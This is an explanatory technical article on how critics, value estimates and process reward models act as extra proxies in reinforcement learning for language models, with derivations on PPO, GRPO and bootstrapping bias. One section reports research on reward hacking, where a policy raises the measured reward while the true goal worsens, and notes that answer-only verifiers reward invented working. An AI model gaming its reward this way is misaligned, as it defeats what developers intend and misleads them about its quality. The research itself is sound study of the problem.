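# Value functions and critics as a second proxy on top of the reward model

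## What are reward models, verifiers, process reward models and critics?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a number called the reward measures how well the action went, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to turn a language model that only continues text into one that follows instructions, writes working code or solves mathematics problems. The system being trained is called the policy, or sometimes the actor. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and each token it picks is an action.

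Most of what people want from a language model has no ready-made numerical measure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual solution, in which the developer learns the objective from human judgements instead of writing a reward formula by hand. The result is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the real goal. Many systems then add another learned estimate on top of the proxy, such as a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come, or a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. These estimates have errors of their own, and their effect on the policy depends on how the training algorithm uses the estimates.

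### The training loop

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into generation, assessment and training. Given an arithmetic word problem as a prompt, for example, the policy writes a solution token by token, sampling each token from its own probabilities, so a second attempt will usually differ from the first. A program or another model then scores the finished solution. The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters slightly, and the loop starts again with new prompts.

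Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the core of the update as

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\, \Psi_t\, g_t, \qquad \text{where } g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the token the policy chose, $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written before that token, $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The gradient $g_t$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely. $\Psi_t$ is a single number that measures how good the choice was. A positive value makes the token more likely, and a negative value makes it less likely.

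The simplest choice for $\Psi_t$ is the score of the whole response. A comma then gets the same credit as the decisive line of algebra, and the updates are noisy because the responses are random samples. Critics and process reward models are both ways to get a better $\Psi_t$.

### The reward people intend and the reward training measures

The intended reward, $R^*(x,y)$, is how good response $y$ to prompt $x$ is by the standards developers care about. Nobody observes it directly. The training loop computes a reward $R(x,y)$. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between $R^*$ and $R$ the proxy gap.

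$R$ usually comes from one of two sources. A reward model is a network that scores a finished response, and its training data are normally human comparisons. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the network learns scores that make those choices probable:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A verifier instead judges whether a finished answer is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* writes its reward as 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. In mathematics the verifier may compare the answer with a stored solution, and in programming it may run a set of tests.

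A reward model combines many human standards into one score, and it can end up rewarding surface features that pleased raters, such as an authoritative tone. A verifier looks more objective, but as Wang and colleagues point out, one that checks only the final answer gives a correct guess with invented working the same score as a sound derivation.

Some differences between $R$ and $R^*$ are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task (2026)* gives the simplest case, in which the measured reward equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant shifts every score by the same amount without changing the ranking, so the highest-scoring response is still the best one. An error in the reward does damage when it favours some responses over others, and it does the most damage when the policy can easily learn to produce the favoured responses.

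### The value and the critic

Now stop the policy halfway through a response. Let it finish from that point a thousand times, score every ending and take the average. The number this procedure approaches is the value of the half-written response:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(x,y) \mid s_t\,\big],$$

with the rest of $y$ written by the current policy. (This form assumes one score at the end and no discounting of later rewards, which is the common arrangement for language models.) The average over a finite number of such continuations is a Monte Carlo value estimate.

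Sampling hundreds of endings at every token would take far too much computation, so a critic learns to predict the value. The critic is typically another large language model that outputs one number per token. Training uses regression to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that responses went on to receive. Many systems also penalize the policy for drifting away from its starting point, and the critic then predicts the reward minus that penalty.

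Besta and colleagues stress a difference between the critic and the reward model that is easy to overlook because the two networks look so similar. The reward model stays frozen while the policy trains, so the objective stays fixed. The critic has to keep changing because the value it estimates depends on the policy. For example, a weak policy that would fail to complete a half-finished proof may be nearly certain to complete it after a thousand more updates.

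A critic lets the training algorithm estimate the advantage, which is how much better a response turned out than the policy's average from that point. The simplest estimate is the reward obtained minus the critic's prediction $\hat V(s_t)$.

There are now two separate ways to be wrong. Reward error is the difference between $R$ and $R^*$. Critic error is the difference between $\hat V$ and $V$. If $V^*(s_t)$ is the average intended reward from the same point, then

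$$\hat V(s_t) - V^*(s_t) \;=\; \underbrace{\hat V(s_t) - V(s_t)}_{\text{critic error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R - R^* \mid s_t\big]}_{\text{average reward error}}.$$

Suppose a reward model gives 0.8 to confident wrong answers that deserve 0, and the policy has reached a point from which it always produces one. The value at that point is 0.8, so a critic that outputs 0.8 has no error, even though the reward is wrong. Now suppose a flawless verifier would accept 70% of the policy's endings from some point, and the critic outputs 0.3. The reward is right, but the critic is off by 0.4.

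The standard check on a critic compares its predictions with the scores $R$ gives to sampled continuations. This can reveal errors in the critic but not flaws in $R$, because those flaws affect both the predictions and the scores.

| Estimate | What it outputs | Where its target comes from | During policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | One score for a finished response | Usually human comparisons | Usually frozen |
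| Verifier | Correct or incorrect, for a finished answer | A stored answer, a test suite or a judging model | Usually fixed |
| Process reward model | A score for each step | Human labels of steps, or the success rate of sampled continuations | Usually frozen |
| Critic | Expected remaining reward at each token | Rewards that the current policy obtained | Updated after each batch |

### What a process reward model learns to predict

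The two entries under "target" in the third row of the table mean quite different things. A process reward model (PRM) scores the intermediate steps of a solution, which gives the policy feedback at many points instead of one. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts PRMs by whether their step labels represent correctness or value.

Correctness labels come mostly from people. Annotators read a solution line by line and mark each step as right, neutral or wrong, as they did for PRM800K, a widely used set of labelled mathematics solutions. The work is slow, and even careful annotators make mistakes. *DeepSeekMath (2024)*, which describes a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

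Value labels need no annotator. *Math-Shepherd (2023)* takes a partial solution, has a language model called the completer finish it several times, and checks the final answers. Its "hard" label marks the step as good if any of the completions reaches the right answer. Its "soft" label is the fraction that do, which *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision (2024)* writes as

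$$c_t = \frac{\text{number of correct completions from step } t}{\text{number of completions from step } t}.$$

The two kinds of label can differ for the same step. A logically valid step may have low value because it doesn't help reach the answer. Conversely, *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model (2025)* describes completers that correct an earlier mistake and still reach the right answer. The hard label then marks the mistaken step as good, and a PRM trained on such labels learns to score such mistakes highly.

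The fraction $c_t$ is a Monte Carlo value estimate, with the answer check as the reward. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models (2025)* likewise treats the success frequency as an estimate of a Q-value, which is the expected reward after a particular action. A PRM that learns to reproduce $c_t$ therefore does almost exactly what a critic does, with two differences. A critic predicts the current policy's success, whereas this PRM predicts the success of the completer, which may be a different model or an old version of the policy. Also, a critic's output is normally compared with the reward, but when training uses each step's PRM score to reward the policy, the value estimate is itself the reward.

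A model that scores finished answers can also resemble a critic. An outcome reward model, in the original sense of the term, predicts at every token whether the response will end in a correct answer. Lambert distinguishes it from a critic mainly by its training data, since it learns from a fixed set of labelled solutions while the critic learns from the current policy's responses.

### Training with a critic and without one

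Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the best-known algorithm that trains a language model with a critic. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms (2017)* introduced it for reinforcement learning in general, and it became the standard method for learning from human feedback. Its objective for each token is

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

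$A_t$ is the advantage, which PPO computes with the critic's help. The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that generated the response. If the advantage is positive, PPO raises the token's probability, but the objective stops increasing once the ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$, which is a 20% increase in probability when $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Clipping limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy, but it doesn't correct errors in the advantage.

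Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, removes the critic. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, the reward model or verifier scores them all, and each response competes with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If one response in a group of four scores 1 and the rest score 0, the successful one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64.

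Besta and colleagues count four large models in a standard PPO system: the policy, the reward model, the critic and a frozen copy of the policy used to measure drift. GRPO drops the critic, and its appeal is largely that this saves a good deal of memory and computation. Recent reasoning models often use GRPO or a related method, although some systems have gone back to PPO because a critic can assign credit token by token.

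A "critic-free" method can still shape the policy with a learned estimate of value, supplied through the reward. *DeepSeekMath* also ran GRPO, which has no critic, with a process reward model, and built its reward-model training data by Math-Shepherd's method. Each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that follow. This version did better than GRPO with one score per response on the two benchmarks in the comparison.

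### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, or overoptimisation, means raising the measured reward without achieving the intended goal, or while harming it. The numbers from the classic measurements are now mainly of historical interest because they come from GPT-3-generation models, but researchers still use the experimental design.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how $R$ and $R^*$ diverge during optimisation. Human raters were too expensive to consult at every point, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy while tracking the proxy and gold scores. They used both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and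 keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they started, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

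with values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that differ between the two methods. The $\alpha$ term captures the early gain and the $\beta$ term the growing cost. For best-of-n, the formula puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and past twice that distance the policy is worse than when it started. Gao and colleagues had fitted this curve on samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it went on to predict results at 60,000. Larger proxy models gave higher peaks. A larger policy, perhaps surprisingly, did not overoptimise more.

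Best-of-n has no critic, so reward error alone was enough to produce the fall. The PPO runs had both reward error and critic error, and the experiment was not designed to separate them. At equal proxy scores, PPO started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-n, but it reached a higher peak gold score. This comparison gives no sign that the critic made things worse, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for it to be conclusive.

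Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, later used the same design to measure how much additional preference data helps. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model, they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score each proxy could produce. This peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, which is very slow. A 500-fold increase in data, the whole range of the experiment, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%. With the smallest proxy, the data rule out linear growth in $M$ but hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$; with the larger proxies, the square root fits better. They also proved, for a simplified model, that no method of using the comparisons can beat this rate. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates the end point of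 reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy, so the result concerns the reward model alone.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which optimizing a flawed proxy can make true reward rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the proxy's error.

### Four uses of a learned estimate

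Gao and colleagues used their proxy models only as the reward. A learned estimate of future reward can enter training in four places, and PPO's critic can fill the first two at once.

- As a baseline. The algorithm subtracts the critic's prediction from the reward the response actually obtained. This reduces noise, and it leaves the average update unchanged even if the prediction is poor, provided the prediction does not depend on the token the policy is about to choose.
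- As a bootstrap target. The algorithm stops waiting for the real reward and uses the critic's prediction at a later point in its place. In the one-step version the advantage is $r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$. If the only score arrives at the end of the response, $r_t$ is zero for every earlier token, and the advantage there is simply the difference between two outputs of the critic. A setting called lambda, part of a method named generalised advantage estimation, fixes how heavily PPO relies on such predictions; at 1 it does not bootstrap at all.
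- As a function that the policy is differentiated through. Some algorithms, mostly in robotics and control, give the critic the action as an input, calculate which small change to the action would raise the critic's output, and adjust the policy to make that change. The slope of the critic then steers the policy directly.
- As the reward. The algorithm pays the policy for the estimate itself, as it does with a process reward model trained on success rates, and the policy gains whenever the estimate goes up, whether or not the solution has improved.

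## When does an error in the critic change what the policy learns?

At lambda = 1, PPO uses the critic only as a baseline, so an error in the critic doesn't change the average update. At any lower lambda, part of the error enters the average update, and the policy learns from the critic's mistakes as well as from the reward. Both results follow from a short calculation, although clipping, normalisation and small samples complicate them in practice.

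### Why a baseline drops out of the average update

For one prompt $x$, the policy's expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

The parameters $\theta$ enter this sum only through the probabilities. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is again an average over responses that the policy writes:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(x,y)\, g_t\Big].$$

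The last step holds because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. As before, $g_t$ is the direction that makes token $t$ more likely. Averaging the terms in the bracket over a batch of sampled responses therefore gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved a general form of this result in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. In their version, the expected reward after each action, written $Q(s,a)$, replaces the reward obtained.

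Now subtract from the reward any number $b(s_t)$ that depends only on the text so far. Its contribution to the average update at that point is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A policy might choose between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The gradient of the chosen token's log-probability with respect to the first token's logit (the raw score the network turns into a probability) is 0.2 when the policy picks the first token and −0.8 when it picks the second. The average is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, and multiplying both terms by a baseline of 0.5 or 500 still gives zero. A terrible critic used as a baseline therefore doesn't change the average update, but it makes individual updates much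 larger and noisier than necessary.

The proof still holds when the baseline uses information the policy doesn't have. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) let the baseline depend on every state and action before the current choice. In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) give a language model's critic the reference solution, which the policy never sees. This causes no bias, because the solution was fixed before the policy chose its token. The critic can't use later tokens of the same response or the response's reward, because those depend on the choice.

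GRPO's baseline breaks this rule slightly, since the group average includes the response's own reward. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that this only shrinks every advantage to $(G-1)/G$ of what it would be if the baseline left out that reward, where $G$ is the number of responses in the group. In a group of four, the factor is three quarters. The direction of the average update stays the same.

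### How bootstrapping lets the error in

Generalised advantage estimation builds the advantage from one-step errors, $\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$. If we add up $k$ of them, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving $k$ steps of real reward plus $\hat V(s_{t+k})$, minus $\hat V(s_t)$. Schulman and colleagues average these estimates over all $k$ with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, and the result simplifies to

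$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$, only the first term remains. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate value estimates cancel and the advantage is the reward obtained minus $\hat V(s_t)$, so the critic acts only as a baseline.

Suppose a response can open with either of two tokens, A or B. Whichever it picks, the policy goes on to answer correctly half the time, so the true value is 0.5 after both. The critic scores the state after A at 0.9 and every other state correctly at 0.5. When the policy picks A, the first one-step error is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, and the next is $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$. All the others are zero until the last token, where the reward arrives and the error is $R - 0.5$. For a response of $T$ tokens, the advantage of A is

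$$\hat A(\text{A}) = 0.4\,(1-\lambda) + \lambda^{T-1}(R - 0.5).$$

The second term averages to zero. The first is a bonus added to A's advantage whether or not the answer is right. It equals 0.4 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.02 at $\lambda = 0.95$, and 0 at $\lambda = 1$. In a 100-token response with $\lambda = 0.95$, A's advantage is about 0.023 when the answer is right and 0.017 when it is wrong, so even wrong answers make A more likely. Token B has no such bonus, and the policy drifts towards A for as long as the critic's error lasts.

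The drift does no harm here because A and B are equally good. If A were worse than B by an amount $d$, and the critic still scored it 0.9 but judged all later states correctly, the policy would favour A whenever $d < 0.4(1-\lambda)/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the limit is about 0.02, so this one error can outweigh only a very small disadvantage. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the limit is 0.4.

Mistakes confined to a single token are the mildest kind. Write $e(s) = \hat V(s) - V(s)$ for the critic error, and set it to zero once the response has ended. The error at the current state works as a baseline and drops out of the average. What remains is

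$$\text{bias}(s_t, a_t) = (1-\lambda) \sum_{k \ge 1} \lambda^{k-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[e(s_{t+k}) \mid s_t, a_t\big].$$

If the critic overrates the next $n$ states by the same amount $e$, the sum is $e(1-\lambda^n)$. An error of 0.4 that lasts for 100 tokens gives a bonus of 0.398 at $\lambda = 0.95$, about twenty times the bonus from the one-token mistake. Long-lasting errors are plausible because adding one token barely changes the critic's input. For example, a critic that overrates an authoritative tone will probably do so for as long as the tone lasts.

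A critic's error can change what the policy learns only if the error depends on which token the policy chooses. An error that is the same after every possible token cancels out of the formula, just as a baseline does.

Schulman and colleagues describe the same method as a form of reward shaping that adds a bonus for moving to a state the critic scores higher and subtracts one for moving to a state it scores lower. When all the bonuses count equally, the gain from entering an overrated state is canceled on leaving it, and the total depends only on where the response started and ended. A lambda below 1 discounts the later loss more than the earlier gain, so part of the gain remains, and a bootstrapping critic in effect adds a second reward to the first.

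### Long responses and the weight on the real reward

The weight on the final reward falls by a factor of lambda with every token that separates it from the choice.

| Lambda | 100 tokens before the reward | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | $5 \times 10^{-23}$ | $2 \times 10^{-223}$ |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-44}$ |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
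| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weights sum to 1, so the critic's predictions gain whatever weight the reward loses. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight on the reward halves about every 14 tokens back from the reward. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces this setting to simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before its only reward, so the training signal for the early tokens comes almost entirely from the critic. That can work if the critic is accurate, because its later predictions carry information about how the answer will turn out.

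The critic can suffer from the same decay. If its training targets use $\lambda < 1$, it learns the values of early tokens mostly from its own predictions at later tokens. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained the critic with $\lambda = 1$ and computed the policy's advantages with $\lambda = 0.95$. An inaccurate critic still biases the policy gradient whenever the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1. They argue that using separate values of $\lambda$ adds no bias, whatever the value function, but their algebra removes only the prediction at the current token and leaves the predictions at later tokens in the formula.

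Yuan and colleagues report a clear case of critic error affecting what a policy learned. They started the critic as a copy of a reward model, which was common practice, and trained the policy on mathematics problems with a rule-based verifier. Responses quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell. Nothing in the verifier appeared to favor short answers, so they examined the critic. The reward model it was copied from had learned to score only finished responses, and it gave low scores to unfinished ones, especially those that had only just begun.

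The bias formula may explain why this would shorten responses. Ending the response brings the real reward, while continuing leads to more states that the critic underrates, so stopping looks better than it is. Training the critic on the starting policy's responses before reinforcement learning, together with the two lambda settings, raised the score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 5.6 to 49.0.

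### When a learned critic adds no bias

Setting lambda to 1 is not the only way to keep critic error out of the average update. Sutton and colleagues consider a critic $f_w(s,a)$ that estimates $Q(s,a)$ directly and replaces the reward altogether. They prove that it gives exactly the right gradient under two conditions. The critic's parameters $w$ must have reached the least-squares fit to $Q$ over the states and actions that the policy visits, which means

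$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q - f_w)\, \nabla_w f_w\big] = 0.$$

The critic must also be "compatible" with the policy:

$$\nabla_w f_w(s,a) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $\mathbb{E}[(Q - f_w)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] = 0$. The critic may still be wrong almost everywhere, but its errors average to zero in every direction the policy can move.

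Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, reached the same idea independently and gave it a geometric form. The values of $Q$ for all states and actions form one long vector. The policy has far fewer parameters than this vector has entries, and the gradient depends only on the vector's projection onto a small subspace defined by those parameters. The critic therefore only has to learn the projection, and any error perpendicular to the subspace leaves the gradient unchanged.

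When two opening tokens, A and B, are equally good and the policy has one parameter, a compatible critic fits a single number, which sets the estimated difference in value between A and B. The true difference is zero, so the least-squares fit is zero and the spurious bonus disappears. PPO's critic produced the bonus because its error was in a direction the policy could move.

Critics for language models do not meet these conditions. Compatibility appears to require a critic that is linear in the policy's gradients, with one critic parameter for each policy parameter. PPO's critic is a separate nonlinear network, and it never reaches the best fit because the policy keeps changing. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a critic's average error, taken alone, is a poor guide to how much the critic will distort what the policy learns.

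Konda and Tsitsiklis also found that bootstrapping the critic weakens the guarantee. Without bootstrapping, they proved that the policy's true gradient goes to zero, so training ends where the gradient gives no direction for improvement. With bootstrapping, they could prove only that the gradient becomes small, and how small depends on how close the critic's lambda is to 1. They still expected the bootstrapping critic to do better in practice because it is less noisy.

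### Methods that follow the critic's slope

Robot controllers often choose continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and related methods differentiate such a policy, $\pi_\theta(s)$, through the critic $\hat Q(s,a)$:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a \hat Q(s,a)\big|_{a = \pi_\theta(s)}\Big].$$

This expression contains no reward term, so rewards affect the policy only through the critic's training, and the policy's objective is the critic's output. The policy's update has no lambda that could restore the real reward, and no baseline whose errors would cancel. However, an error that is the same for all actions does not affect the update, because it has no slope with respect to the action.

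A critic can estimate values accurately and still have the wrong slope. Suppose its output is the true $Q$ plus $0.01 \sin(1000a)$. The output is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope with respect to $a$ can be off by 10. Each update then moves the policy towards nearby actions that the critic overrates. New data can correct the critic once the policy tries those actions, but only if the critic is still learning.

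Language models choose from a fixed list of tokens, so there is no gradient to follow from one token to the next. PPO and GRPO instead adjust the probabilities of sampled tokens, so the update treats the advantage as a constant.

### What the averages leave out

The baseline proof assumes an exact average of an unmodified update over fresh samples. Real training meets none of these conditions, so the critic can affect the policy even at $\lambda = 1$.

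Clipping removes some terms from the sum that has to cancel. It does nothing at first because, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes, the probability ratios all equal 1 while the old and new policies are identical. But PPO usually takes several steps on each batch, and from the second step on, the sign of the advantage determines the side on which clipping acts. Suppose a response earned 0.7. If the critic predicted 0.5, the advantage is 0.2, and the upward push on a token's probability stops once it has risen by 20%. If the critic predicted 0.9, the advantage is −0.2, and the downward push stops once the probability has fallen by 20%.

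*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) observes that this design relies on the signs of the advantages being right. The design also sets no limit when the advantage is negative and the token has already become more likely. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the effect of clipping with random rewards, which contain nothing to learn. Clipping on the low side made the policy's choices more varied, and clipping on the high side made them less varied. Clipping can therefore change a policy even without a useful signal, and a critic that changes the signs of the advantages changes which kind of clipping applies.

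Many systems also normalise advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this changes the exact gradient direction, and small batches make both statistics noisy. Normalisation mattered in Q-Prop, a method for robot control that used a baseline that depended on the action and added a correction term to remove the resulting bias. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the code normalised the main term but not the correction, which accidentally put some bias back, and that this bias was crucial to Q-Prop's reported gains.

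Old data cause a different problem. Suppose an earlier policy $\mu$ wrote the responses and the algorithm doesn't correct for this. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[(R - b)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[R\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + b\, \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

When the responses come from an old policy, the baseline no longer cancels out of the expected update. A higher baseline pushes the new policy away from the old one, and a lower baseline keeps it close. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) finds that baselines help here by giving less weight to failed responses, which also limits how much the policy can learn from them. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) proves that for a broad class of such updates, the best policy can be a stationary point in only two ways. One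 is to reweight every response by its probability under the new policy relative to the old, which becomes far too noisy for long texts. The other is to combine a KL penalty with one particular baseline, the best achievable value of reward minus the penalty. The paper also shows that shifting the baseline by a constant can make the policy more cautious about responses that the data barely cover. PPO's ratio $\rho_t$ restores the cancellation at each token, but only until clipping takes effect.

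With small samples, the choice of baseline can affect learning even when the average update is exactly right. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) compared baselines set equally far above and below the one that gives the least noise. The results were quite different, even though both baselines give the same average update and the same amount of noise, which in standard theory should mean the same learning speed.

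When the baseline is low, most sampled actions get a positive advantage, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat them. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most of the advantages negative, and the policy keeps trying alternatives. In their simplest test, one action had a reward of 1, the other had a reward of 0, and the baseline was −1, so even the action with zero reward had an advantage of 1. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs settled on that action.

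With three actions that paid 1, 0.7 and 0, even the baseline with the least noise could leave the policy stuck on the 0.7 action. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 was noisier but led to the best action with certainty, because every update made that action more likely. Results were similar in a simulated maze, where the agent with the lowest baseline settled on a policy that never reached any goal. Agents with higher baselines earned more but did not fully converge on the best route.

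The direction of the error therefore matters for a critic used only as a baseline. A critic that underrates everything tends to make the policy commit early, while one that overrates everything delays commitment. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) supports this account. In the setting it covers, a value baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive, and noise reduction cannot explain the benefit. The theory in both works concerns natural policy gradient, an algorithm that takes very large steps when it samples an unlikely action. Chung and colleagues proved that the ordinary gradient eventually finds the best action in the two-action problem, although in practice it could stay stuck for a long time. Large batches should weaken the effect, since their updates are closer to the average update, which does not depend on the baseline.

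### How much bootstrapping costs in practice

Batch size offers a way to tell noise from bias, because a larger batch averages away noise but leaves bias as it was. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, built a large comparison of PPO and GRPO on this idea. They ask how closely each method's update points along the true gradient of the measured reward, and describe each method by two numbers. The first, $c$, is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true gradient. They call it alignment, a term that here has nothing to do with human values. The second, $\nu$, is the noise scale, which is the variance of the update from a single response divided by the squared length of the average update. For a batch of $B$ responses, their cosine model predicts

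$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

As $B$ grows, the predicted cosine rises towards $c$ but never passes it, so extra data cannot raise it above the limit set by a biased critic. Suppose GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$, while PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$ (invented numbers). With 100 responses per update, PPO's cosine is 0.24 and GRPO's is 0.16. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 4,300 responses. Wei and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that for a simple estimator with no critic the noise scale grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. Longer tasks may therefore need larger batches before a critic-free method matches one with a critic.

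The experiments included more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The simplest tasks were Pendulum, in which the policy swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, in which it controls a simulated runner. Each task lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions. The language-model runs trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and a 4-billion-parameter model to carry out computer tasks by typing commands in up to 64 turns. Both methods used the same policy objective, so they differed mainly in how they computed advantages.

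PPO's lambda depended on the task length $H$ through $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$, which keeps the weight on the real reward from vanishing in long responses. For long tasks, the first action's weight on the real reward was about 0.00005 at $\alpha = 0.1$ (the heaviest bootstrapping), 0.14 at $\alpha = 0.5$, and 0.51 at $\alpha = 1.5$ (the lightest). By the bias formula, a critic error that lasts for the whole response would reach the first token almost in full at the heaviest setting and at about half its size at the lightest.

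The table gives the outcome at the largest batch size tested and, in brackets, the batch size from which that outcome held. "GRPO" or "PPO" means that method led by more than twice the standard error, and "tie" means neither did.

| Task | Actions | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | GRPO (4) | GRPO (4) | GRPO (4) |
| Pendulum | 25 | GRPO (256) | GRPO (1,024) | GRPO (1,024) |
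| Pendulum | 200 | GRPO (65,536) | Tie (65,536) | Tie (65,536) |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | GRPO (16) | GRPO (16) | GRPO (16) |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | GRPO (4,096) | Tie (16,384) | PPO |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | Tie (256) | PPO | PPO |
| Mathematics | – | GRPO (1,024) | Tie (1,024) | Tie (256) |
| Computer tasks | – | Not tested | Tie (2,048) | Tie (2,048) |

PPO generally led with small batches. With larger batches, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO in six of seven settings, but it overtook the two versions with less bootstrapping only in the shorter control tasks. In mathematics, with 1,024 responses per update, GRPO averaged 48.3% over five benchmarks, the two versions of PPO with less bootstrapping averaged 48.1% and 47.9%, and heavily bootstrapped PPO averaged 46.3%. The two-point loss is real but modest, given that heavy bootstrapping leaves early tokens with practically no direct signal from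 the reward.

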